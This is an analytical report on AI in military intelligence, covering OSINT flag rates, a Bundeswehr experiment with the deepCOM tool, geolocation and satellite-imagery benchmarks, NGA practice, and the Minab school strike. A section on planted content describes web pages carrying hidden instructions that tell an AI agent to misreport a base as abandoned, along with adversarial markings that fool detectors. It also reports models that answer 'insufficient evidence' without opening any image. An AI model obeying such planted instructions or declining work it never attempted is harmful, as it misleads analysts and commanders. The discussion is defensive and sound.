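As with network alerts, most flags will be wrong if few posts are relevant. Software that finds 94% of relevant posts and wrongly flags 6% of the rest scores 0.94 on a test in which half the posts are relevant. If only 100 posts in 10,000 are relevant, about one in seven of its flags is right. The flagged posts are a useful reading list for an analyst but a poor basis for automatic reports.

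Entity extraction has a worse record. According to the same 2026 review, models systematically fail to pick out the names of threat actors and the technical traces they leave. The underlying tests date from 2024, and newer models probably do better. Automatic tags are still useful for finding articles, where a mistake wastes only a moment, but using them to add names to a watch list could put the wrong person under surveillance.

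Translation can be divided between machines and people in the same way. A rough machine translation is enough to show that an Arabic article is about an airfield. If a report depends on whether the article said that aircraft "left" or "were said to have left", a linguist should read the original sentence.

### The Khan Shaykhun experiment

The most direct evidence on search and summaries comes from an experiment by Nitzl and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They recruited 30 students from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. They excluded one student for technical reasons, which left 14 with AI and 15 without. All 29 were serving soldiers.

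The participants had to brief a commander on the sarin attack that killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Syria, on 4 April 2017. They worked from 50 news articles that all contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third had nothing to do with it. Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions in their own words, with at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely each of a series of statements was and how confident they were in each rating.

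The AI group used deepCOM, a tool built by the German company Aleph Alpha, which employs one of the four authors. DeepCOM answered questions directly and showed the supporting passage. It also shortened articles and tagged people, organisations, places and times. The control group had the same screen with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Seven experienced analysts, whose answers set the standard for scoring, did the task without AI or a time limit and took 3 hours 49 minutes on average.

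The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the control group 11.5. The gap is about 1.07 standard deviations, calculated from the published means, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would rank at about the 86th percentile of the control group. The table groups the questions by the kind of answer required and gives effect sizes calculated the same way from Nitzl and colleagues' published figures for each task.

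| Kind of answer | AI group, points | Control group, points | Effect in each task, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts, such as who controlled the town | 7.1 | 4.6 | 1.2 and 1.7 |
| Longer factual answers, such as how the US struck back | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Explanations and arguments | 5.7 | 4.1 | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 |

The gains on explanations and arguments were not statistically significant, and Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helps less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. With 14 people in one group and 15 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Two of the three argumentative tasks also came near the end, when both groups were running out of time.

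The AI group's probability estimates were closer to the experts' by about 0.73 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 1.5. Nitzl and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. An ordinary t-test on the same averages gives a p-value of about 0.06, so this result is much less secure than the result for answers.

Better answers did not make people more confident in their sources. Participants' confidence averaged 2.02 on a three-point scale, while the experts' averaged 2.38, and the AI group's ratings were no closer to the experts' than the control group's. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that time pressure made everyone feel they had missed something. This restraint is fairly good news compared with the drone experiments, in which a robot's worthless agreement raised people's confidence. But a commander could not have used the stated confidence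 to tell the better briefings from the worse ones.

Nitzl and colleagues also compare the experts' 3 hours 49 minutes with the AI group's 30 minutes and conclude that AI saved time. The comparison doesn't support this, because the control group also had 30 minutes and the experts had no reason to hurry. The experiment shows that people with AI got more done in a fixed time than people with a keyword search. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the soldiers added. That matters because, across many other experiments, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

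### When sources disagree or have no answer

The attack was a demanding test because governments disagreed about it. The US, Britain, France and Germany said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said Syrian aircraft had bombed a place where insurgents stored or made it. The experiment measured agreement with seven German military analysts, which is a reasonable standard for factual questions. On contested questions, a tool that favoured the same sources as the analysts would score well even if those sources were wrong.

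DeepCOM's search also gave wrong answers to two trick questions that had no answer in the articles. The questions were which other nations had joined the US air strike, and what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The correct answers were "none" and "nothing", but according to Nitzl and colleagues, the model always found some passage that could seem to answer the question. The AI group still beat the control group on 20 of the 21 questions, including at least one of these two, so some participants may have read the passage and rejected the answer.

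Intelligence analysts often need to check that something has not happened, for example that a second brigade has not moved or that no one else has claimed an attack. When their search tool finds nothing, it should report that, along with how many articles it searched and in which languages. When accounts conflict, it should list each one and who holds it instead of choosing one.

deepCOM's summaries became more reliable when its developers switched to deleting parts of sentences, but deletion can also remove information a commander needs. Earlier versions, written in the model's own words, had mixed in knowledge from its training data. In an example that Nitzl and colleagues give, the original sentence describes an air strike on a small rebel-held town, and the summary drops "rebel-held". One of the commander's questions was who controlled the area, so a reader who relied on the summary would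 have missed the answer, even though everything in it was faithful to the article.

### What models can do without a person

Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* that AI models are on track to take over strategic analysis from people by combining satellite images, phone-location traces, social media and documents in one system that answers questions. They also ran what they call a preliminary uplift study, which usually compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Even a large uplift would mainly support the augmented model, because it would show that the system helps people do the analysis, not that it can do the analysis alone.

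Geolocation offers better tests of models working alone, because someone usually knows where a picture was taken. Georgia Tech (2026) describes the method of Casapu, a world champion at the location-guessing game GeoGuessr. He starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, then narrows the area by vegetation, landscape and architecture. Researchers enlisted him to test how well AI models do the same.

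Bellingcat, a group known for open-source investigations, ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, but the image-search tool Google Lens beat most of the other models. That April, Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins had compared the new models to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster but leaves the cook to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

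Performance also depends on where an image was taken. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models with web search on 810 images from around the world. Models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, and web search did not reliably help when an image contained few clues. An armed force should therefore test a geolocation tool on images from the region where it will operate.

Models have improved since then, but *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) found in November that the best of 23 AI agents still trailed an expert. The agents could move around Street View scenes to look for clues. More failures came from declining to answer or running out of permitted steps than from misreading the scene. The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, but in a hybrid system it could be a sensible deferral to an analyst, provided the agent declines the pictures it would have got wrong. Running out of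 steps is less useful because it may only mean the agent searched badly. Every agent also struggled to find and count objects, which an analyst might need to do with a video of a military convoy.

Geolocation suits the augmented model because a proposed location is much easier to check than to find. An analyst who might need a day to place a photograph of a bridge can compare it with other pictures of the suggested bridge in minutes. The analyst should do this before any further reasoning. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports tests in which models were better at identifying a picture's location than its date, and better at the date than the photographer. When a model got the location wrong, it often got the other two wrong as well.

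### Invented facts

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, partly because they guess when they lack the answer. A model's guessing rate is how often it gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on questions it can't answer correctly.

The share of a model's answers that are false depends on both its guessing rate and how much it knows. Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions about an obscure brigade, and the model knows the answers to 40. With a guessing rate of 60%, it makes up answers to 36 of the other 60, so nearly half of its answers are false. With a rate of 5%, only three of its 43 answers are false. If the model knew 90 of the 100 answers, even the 60% rate would produce only six false ones. Guessing therefore does the most damage on little-known subjects, which are common in intelligence work and on which the analyst is least likely to notice a false answer.

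OSINT tools can look facts up, which should reduce guessing but does not prevent it, as deepCOM's answers to the trick questions show. A unit can measure how often its own tool guesses by removing the answers to some test questions from the document collection, mixing those questions with others, and counting how often the tool answers them anyway.

### Lost provenance and repeated sources

Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and who passed it on, is easy to lose. A resident posts that "people say" tanks crossed a river, a news agency reports that residents saw tanks, and a newspaper writes that tanks crossed. An AI summary of the newspaper article then enters the intelligence database as "armour crossed the river on Monday". If the search tool returns that summary beside the article, the same rumour appears to come from two sources.

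Software can prevent part of this without any judgement. It can save each post, with the time and address, before anyone deletes it. It can also attach an identifier that later steps copy automatically, so no model has to write a citation from memory, and check that a quoted passage appears in the source. AI summaries belong in a separate store that the search tool does not treat as evidence.

Repetition is harder to deal with. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI can verify an event by comparing sources, because reports from several places add credibility. That holds only if the reports are independent. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 50%. Five independent reports raise it to almost 99%, but five outlets that copied the first report leave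 it at 50%.

Software can spot copied stories by comparing wording and publication times. This is harder when each outlet has used AI to rewrite the story, though a shared mistake, such as the same misspelt name, can still reveal a common origin. An analyst also needs to ask how the original source could have known what it reported, which often means contacting someone or drawing on knowledge that isn't in the text.

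### Planted content

An opponent who knows that software reads the web can publish pages designed to mislead the software. A page can contain hidden instructions, such as one telling an AI agent to describe a base as abandoned. A plausible false story may be more dangerous, as it was in Canale's network tests, and anyone can publish one. An opponent could put the same claim about a troop withdrawal on 200 small websites in several languages, most of which no analyst would ever open. A collection tool that ranks claims by frequency would then put the false one at the top.

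In the network tests, the hybrid system stopped such attacks by using other records the intruder couldn't change. The equivalent in OSINT is to require support from at least one source the opponent is unlikely to control, such as a commercial satellite picture or a witness known to the analyst, before a claim enters a report. The agent that reads web pages should also be unable to access classified files or send messages, so that a hidden instruction can't make it leak anything.

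Fake pictures are another form of planted content, and people are not reliable at spotting them. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested a training course for intelligence analysts. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary, 32 analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to 81% after 30 minutes of instruction, and their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 percentage points. If half the images were real, accuracy on the AI-generated ones rose by only about 4 points. The course mainly taught analysts to stop rejecting real pictures, which matters because an opponent gains if they dismiss a real photograph of an atrocity as fake. But trained analysts still misjudged about one image in five, so their visual judgment should not settle whether a picture is real. Tracing who first posted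 it and finding other pictures of the same scene provide better evidence.

### What US standards demand of a report

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015) requires their analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine tradecraft standards. Reports must describe how credible their sources are, including possible bias and deception. They must separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider other explanations, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones.

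Words for likelihood have fixed meanings, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). A report must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because likelihood concerns the event and confidence concerns the evidence. For example, a report can call an attack "likely" and state low confidence in a separate sentence if the only evidence comes from one blogger.

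ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as ICD 206, requires sourcing information in every distributed version of a report that it covers, with limited exceptions. This information can include citations, descriptions of individual sources, and a summary of the source base. According to pangearesearch's *Show Your Work*, the rule requires a citation whenever a judgement or a confidence level depends on a source, even if the report doesn't quote it. ODNI's *ICD 208 Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) adds that readers should be able to find and retrieve the sources. A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, covers public and commercial information. According to one practitioner's guide, *ICS 206–01*, the standard also covers how to cite AI-generated reports.

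ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers the question of analytic bias to ICD 203, so using AI does not relax the rules for analysis.

### Can an automated report meet them?

An automated report can meet most requirements of form. Software can number citations, restrict likelihood words to those on the list, keep confidence in a separate sentence, and block any report that lacks a source description. It can also convert between likelihood scales more reliably than a tired officer. For example, an 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale but "likely" on the NATO scale that Nitzl and colleagues used.

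The requirements of substance are much harder to meet. A citation should identify what a judgement depends on, but a language model can write a sentence from its training data and then attach an article that happens to agree. One test is to remove the cited article and run the system again. If the judgement and the confidence stay the same, and no other cited source supports them, the judgement did not depend on the article.

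An automated analyst would need more than a low guessing rate. Its likelihood words would also have to be calibrated. A system that calls events "likely" meets the US definition only if 55–80% of them happen, and checking this takes many questions with known outcomes. The system also could not decline every hard question, because under ICD 203 analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

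A person may not improve the final judgement. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best model was better than experienced managers at predicting which business ventures would raise the most money, and teams of people and AI did no better than that model alone. However, the researchers could compare every forecast with the money raised. Nobody has a comparable record for questions such as who released the gas in Khan Shaykhun, so a force can't yet show that an automated assessment of such a question deserves trust. Until it can, a person should write the assessment.

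OSINT products that contain no judgements can be fully automated, such as a daily list of foreign headlines with machine translations, links to the originals and a clear label. ICD 203 already requires every US intelligence agency to review its reports against the directive's standards, and these reviews could be used to test more ambitious automated products. Reviewers could grade automated and human reports together without knowing which is which, and open the cited sources to check them. If a report cites 12 sources and each takes five minutes to check, the review would take an hour, about as long as an analyst would need to check the same report before release.

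## Which model suits geospatial analysis?

Analysts make geospatial intelligence from imagery and location data, much of it from their own side's satellites and drones. They usually know where an image came from, so their main difficulties are the number of images and working out what they mean. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that pace, reviewing Maxar's imagery alone would take about 31,000 analysts. Software therefore has to examine most images without an analyst, but it does not have to decide what they mean.

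### From image to report

Geospatial analysis begins with tasking, which means choosing what a satellite or drone will photograph and when. Much of this is scheduling, which software already speeds up. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported that a simplified ordering tool had cut the time to create a request from 60 minutes to five in military exercises. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth was then the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the armed forces and the government.

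The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model scans each image, draws a box around anything that resembles its training examples, and gives the box a label and a score. Change detection compares images of the same place from different dates. The software first corrects for differences in light and lines the images up, because a shift of one pixel along a roof edge can look like a new wall. It then marks the remaining differences.

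Tracking links detections of the same object over time. This is fairly easy with drone video, because a truck moves only slightly between frames, but satellites leave gaps between images. A truck driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 5,000 after an hour. If the larger area holds 50 similar trucks, software has little basis for choosing which one to track. Ships are easier to follow because there are fewer of them and many broadcast their identity by radio. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes Chinese systems that combine these broadcasts with satellite images and coastal sensors to flag ships that loiter or change formation.

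In the last stage, interpretation, an analyst works out what a site is for, who uses it and what the activity there means, then writes the report.

### Why detection is easier to automate than interpretation

People can usually check a detector's output by looking at the image. If the image is sharp enough, two trained people will mostly agree on whether a shape is a truck. Developers can therefore collect thousands of labelled images of trucks, train a detector on some and test it on the others. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct, because another satellite can photograph the same place.

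An image may not show what a building is for. Even a sharper picture might not distinguish a barracks from a factory hostel. That may take an intercepted call, a company register or some knowledge of how local factories house their staff. In *Human-On-The-Loop*, an article written mostly by NGA staff for a 2020 report, Arthur, Ayers and colleagues wrote that "we can automate the 'GEO' but we cannot automate the 'INT.'" "Cannot" now looks too strong, because language models can read documents alongside images. But their reason still holds. Analysts interpret imagery using other intelligence and knowledge of history, geography and engineering, and a system without that information has little basis for interpreting an image, however good its computer vision is.

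Detection ranges from easy to very hard. Pierson, a former director of analysis at NGA, notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while targeting may depend on telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian models. Labelled images for such fine distinctions are hard to obtain and go out of date as an opponent modifies its equipment.

### Precision, recall and a second look

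Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the score threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so the right setting depends on what happens to a detection afterwards.

Suppose a force searches 20,000 square kilometres for 20 missile launchers, and software cuts the images into a million tiles. A detector with 90% recall that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the empty tiles produces about 1,018 detections, of which 18 are launchers, a precision of 1.8%. This output is nearly worthless as a map of enemy launchers but excellent as a list of places to photograph again, because it rules out 99.9% of the area and misses only two launchers.

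Suppose a higher-resolution satellite then photographs all 1,018 places, and a second detector keeps 95% of the launchers and 2% of the false alarms. About 17 launchers and 20 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 46%, overall recall is still about 86%, and an analyst can examine the 37 places in a morning. Using one sensor's detections to direct another is called cueing. These figures hold only if the second detector makes different mistakes from the first. A fuel tanker that resembles a launcher from above could trigger false alarms from both.

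### When the images change

Detectors perform worse when new images differ from their training data, for example in season, terrain, sensor or viewing angle. This problem is called domain shift. A detector trained on summer images may rely on the contrast between a dark tank and pale ground, which disappears when snow covers both.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program whose accuracy was far below its stated confidence when the imagery changed. The program first worked with angled views of one surface-to-surface missile. A second sensor then supplied views of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

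These are rough, spoken figures from one test, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is too wide to be explained by rounding. The false confidence did more harm than the low accuracy, because a hybrid system can cope with a weak detector if the weak cases get low scores and are sent to an analyst. If this program had been allowed to put everything above 0.85 on the map, and its confidence was about the same in every case, three in four symbols would have been wrong and no analyst would have seen them first.

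The system already has each image's sensor, angle and date, so some shifts are easy to catch without looking at the picture. If any of these falls outside the conditions in which the detector was tested, a simple rule can send every detection to a person, whatever its score.

The best-known accuracy figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Maven now supplies detections to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence feeds and helps staff find and rank targets. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Kyiv Independent reports the same figures as accuracy in identifying a tank, and says Maven's accuracy was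 30% in snow.

These figures are out of date. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, although it gives no new accuracy rate. The rate of correct identification also doesn't show how many tractors the software labelled as tanks, and Military Times gives no matching figure for analysts in bad weather, who would presumably have done worse too. Still, the same software lost half its accuracy when conditions changed, so a detector's accuracy figure means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

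Retraining can recover some of the loss. *Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled with satellite images at first but improved substantially after further training on limited data. Whitworth described GAMBLER, an NGA field system that lets units train a detector for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. A unit that does this should keep back some of its local images for testing, since those tests may be the only evidence that the new model works.

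### What newer models can do

Vision-language models take images and text together and answer questions in words, so researchers can test them on interpretation as well as detection. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 of them on 10,738 military-related satellite images from 24 countries and regions. The images showed airports, ports, barracks, radar facilities, training grounds and launch sites. Most questions offered four possible answers.

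| Task | Best of 43 models | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify what changed between images | 94% | 94% | 87% |
| Classify the type of site | 88% | 41% | 88% |
| Say whether an object is present | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Infer what a site is used for | 67% | 40% | 67% |
| Count objects | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Mark an object's position with a box | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The best model inferred a site's use correctly in only two cases out of three, which is consistent with the argument for keeping people involved in interpretation. Scores for counting and locating objects were even lower, so detection is also difficult for these models. The low scores are partly due to strict scoring of boxes. Lai and colleagues divided the area shared by the model's box and the true box by the total area they covered, and required the result to exceed a threshold. In an image with 50-centimetre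 pixels, a launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 24 by 6 pixels. A box of the right size but one metre too far to the side scores 0.5, although it would still direct an analyst to the right spot. Gemini's score of zero may also reflect a mismatch in how it writes coordinates. GPT-5.4 had an advantage because it drafted descriptions and questions that people then corrected.

The two named models have nearly opposite strengths. GPT-5.4 is strong at detecting change, but it would give a wrong answer more often than a right one if asked what the changed site was for.

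*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 19 models and 28 tasks. The models did well on some questions about the whole image but poorly on precise location and reasoning over time. They also struggled to match radar images with ordinary photographs, which matters because radar works at night and through cloud. On some tasks, models did about as well when they received only the question and no image. The wording of a question can supply much of the answer, as when an analyst asks what "this naval base" is for. A quick test is to repeat the question without the image. If the answer stays the same, the image may have contributed nothing.

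Models released since then are better. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026) reports that several frontier models approach or exceed specialist performance in understanding satellite imagery. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) tested twelve models on changes to land over four decades. The best four answered 81–85% of 226 questions correctly on all three attempts, a stricter standard than one correct answer. GPT-6 Sol was among those four, but GPT-6 Luna, from the same family, scored 19%, below the 24% it could have scored by always giving the most common answer. An agency therefore can't rely on a large model's test results to justify fielding a smaller model from the same family.

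In the same tests, three of OpenAI's models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46–67% of their runs on 41 recognition questions that needed a map. In most of the runs that ended this way, the model had not opened a single image. A hybrid system would therefore send these questions to a person without any check on whether they were hard. Logging which images the model opens would make this visible. *EarthRecord* concerns land change, so good results on it don't establish that a model can recognise a disguised command post.

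### How NGA uses AI

NGA already divides the work roughly along these lines. In June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, said that computer vision runs first and helps show which images deserve attention. The analyst then works out what they mean, and the agency feeds the analyst's notes back into its AI systems (MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). If analysts annotate only the images that the software selects, an object that the software always overlooks never becomes a training example.

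The volume also limits what people can check. In 2025 Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. Checking two million detections at ten seconds each would take about 700 eight-hour shifts. CSIS states that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, but they can probably do this only for detections that somebody intends to use.

Some NGA products reach readers without human review. In June 2025 Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that NGA had adopted a standard border for them reading "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth described some of this material as entirely machine-generated and said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know that. Software fills in a matrix on each product to show whether a machine analysed the image or handled the distribution.

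The matrix matters because "no human hands" can describe two arrangements. A product is hybrid if an analyst studied the image and software only sent out the result, and fully automated if software did both. NGA did not release the template, so outsiders can't see whether it also shows how often such products are right in similar conditions. A commander would need to know that to decide how far to rely on a product. Whitworth said a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safety of navigation.

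NGA also accredits the models themselves. It announced a pilot scheme in August 2024, and by May 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them used by its own Maven programme. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, the scheme is meant to apply common standards for accuracy, precision, location errors and, above all, distinction. Distinction means telling combatants from non-combatants and enemies from everyone else. Whitworth did not say in his speech what scores a model needs to pass.

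Pierson complains, fairly, that approval processes freeze a model while the enemy's equipment keeps changing. But an update that improves a detector's performance in snow may also worsen it in the desert. NGA could address both concerns by testing every update on the same set of images and giving the model's users the results for each season and sensor.

The agency's use of AI is still growing. In May 2026 its new director, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, set out three lines of effort that AI is meant to support, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Director Focused On AI Support for Mission, Transformation, And Workforce*.

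Between 85% and 90% of the contracts awarded so far under Luno, NGA's programme for buying unclassified commercial monitoring, use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

An opponent can create domain shift on purpose by using camouflage, which causes misses. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. This is one manufacturer's experience with drones near the front, and satellites may do better or worse.

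Benchmarks probably understate the problem. When Lai and colleagues hid random parts of their images, the best model still scored 82%, but a soldier with a net covers the parts that give a launcher away. Repeated photographs also help less than they seem to. If a detector had an independent 60% chance of finding a launcher on each pass, it would miss the launcher three times running in only about 6% of cases. But the passes aren't independent, because a net that hides the launcher on one pass will usually hide it on the next. A second look with radar or a heat sensor is therefore more useful than another photograph.

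Decoys cause false alarms. Suppose the opponent in the earlier search sets out 100 inflatable launchers, and 60 of them get past both detectors. The analyst now has 97 places to examine instead of 37, and precision falls from 46% to about 18%. The decoys also use up satellite time. A decoy's surroundings often reveal it, for example through a lack of wheel tracks or fuel deliveries. Noticing this takes several images and some knowledge of how a missile unit operates, so it belongs with interpretation.

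Adversarial patterns are markings designed to mislead a particular detector. The designer calculates which small changes to a picture would lower the detector's score for "truck", then paints them on a real truck so that the software misses it, though a person would still see an oddly painted truck. To do this, the designer needs the detector or a close copy of it. The method is harder to use outdoors than on a screen because the pattern has to work from a distance and in changing light. Defense One treated the Air Force failure as a reminder that an enemy could spoof such systems, but the test it described involved only a change of sensor. None of the accuracy figures above gives a separate result for decoys or adversarial patterns, so a force has to test its detectors against its own best attempts to fool them.

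### Where to put people

Full automation suits cueing and wide-area monitoring, and the software can also order follow-up images itself. A false alarm directly wastes one image, as long as the map shows an unreviewed "detection" and not a "launcher". The Air Force is already experimenting with automated tracking and with software that predicts where to point sensors, according to ExecutiveGov. Such software needs a cap on follow-up images so that decoys can't use up all the satellite time. It also needs to photograph some places at random, because otherwise it will keep returning to areas where it has found things before and could miss a new base elsewhere. Tracking can run without an analyst until a gap in observation is long enough for the software to confuse two vehicles. An analyst should then decide whether the track continues.

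Change detection suits the hybrid model. Software can log routine changes on its own, such as those caused by snow, tides and harvests, or new cars in a supermarket car park. An analyst should see every change at a listed site, and changes elsewhere that score above a threshold. A change should also prompt a new check of what the site is, since an outdated record reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab. Labels could expire after a year without review, because a building can get a new owner without any difference visible in satellite images.

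Identifying what a site is and who uses it should stay augmented. Software can collect ten years of images, list similar sites and set out the evidence for each possible use, and the analyst then decides. Whitworth told Defense One (2025) that people in this business always look for corroboration before they claim positive identification. That corroboration has to come from another source, such as a radar image or an intercepted call.

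Pierson wants machine-first detection to be the default, with analysts required to justify manual scanning. Given the volume of imagery, that is right for most pictures. But Arthur and colleagues warn that analysts who look at less imagery will become less sensitive to the faint signs their assessments depend on. Analysts could maintain that skill through regular practice, scanning the randomly chosen images by hand before seeing the software's detections. This would also let the agency count what its detectors miss.

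## What did the Minab school strike show about human approval at speed?

Working out what a building is used for is the part of geospatial analysis that most needs a person. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US policy requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026), and several groups had reportedly reviewed this one. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so the public account combines evidence that outsiders can check with unnamed officials' statements to reporters.

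### What outside evidence establishes

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The New Indian Express reports that a playground and sports markings appeared years before the strike. The school also had a website and active social media accounts.

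Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the morning of the strike from video, satellite imagery and interviews. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and school staff in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. Some children were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. The number of munitions that struck the school is still unknown.

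Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians in war, spent months checking identities against open sources. According to Associated Press, it named 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children. News outlets report the Iranian state media's figure differently. Associated Press gives it as 168 dead in all, while Straight Arrow News gives it as at least 168 children and 14 teachers. The higher version is hard to reconcile with Airwars' list, and may come from mistaking the total for the number of children.

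The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that a precision strike hit the school around the same time as the attacks on the naval base. In September an independent UN fact-finding mission attributed the deaths to US Tomahawk missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission also found no sign of military use at the school, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission called the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm what the building was "more than mere negligence".

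The mission is not a court, and the White House dismissed its report. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible. But Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### How the wrong label survived

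Most of what is known about the cause comes from people familiar with the unpublished inquiry. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). US intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility. An analyst studying possible targets noticed changes there and recorded them in 2019, in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. An official went further, telling the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school.

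The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies", but it remains the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. One missed update can therefore leave a school on the target list and off the no-strike list, so an officer who compares the two finds no conflict.

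Old records were a familiar problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. The critical updates took more than a year.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a July 2026 CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform had displayed warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated intelligence on mobile and higher-threat targets first, which left many fixed sites unverified. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings, and two of them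 gave "expediency" as the reason.

Updating records of mobile targets first makes sense if the main aim is to hit them, since a launcher, unlike a building, can move within an hour. But a strike based on an outdated launcher record will often just waste a missile, while one based on an outdated building record can hit a school. Ranking records by the harm a mistake could cause would have put fixed sites near homes and streets much higher on the list.

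Bloomberg's later reporting, as relayed by The New Indian Express, describes reviews by intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and says confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of commanders who went ahead despite warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were so common that none stood out. If 600 of 1,000 records carry the same "out of date" notice, it gives a commander almost no reason to worry about any particular record.

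The warnings also did not stop a target from going ahead unless somebody chose to act on them. The platform could instead hold back any target with an expired record until a named officer had examined a new image or signed an approval to use the old one.
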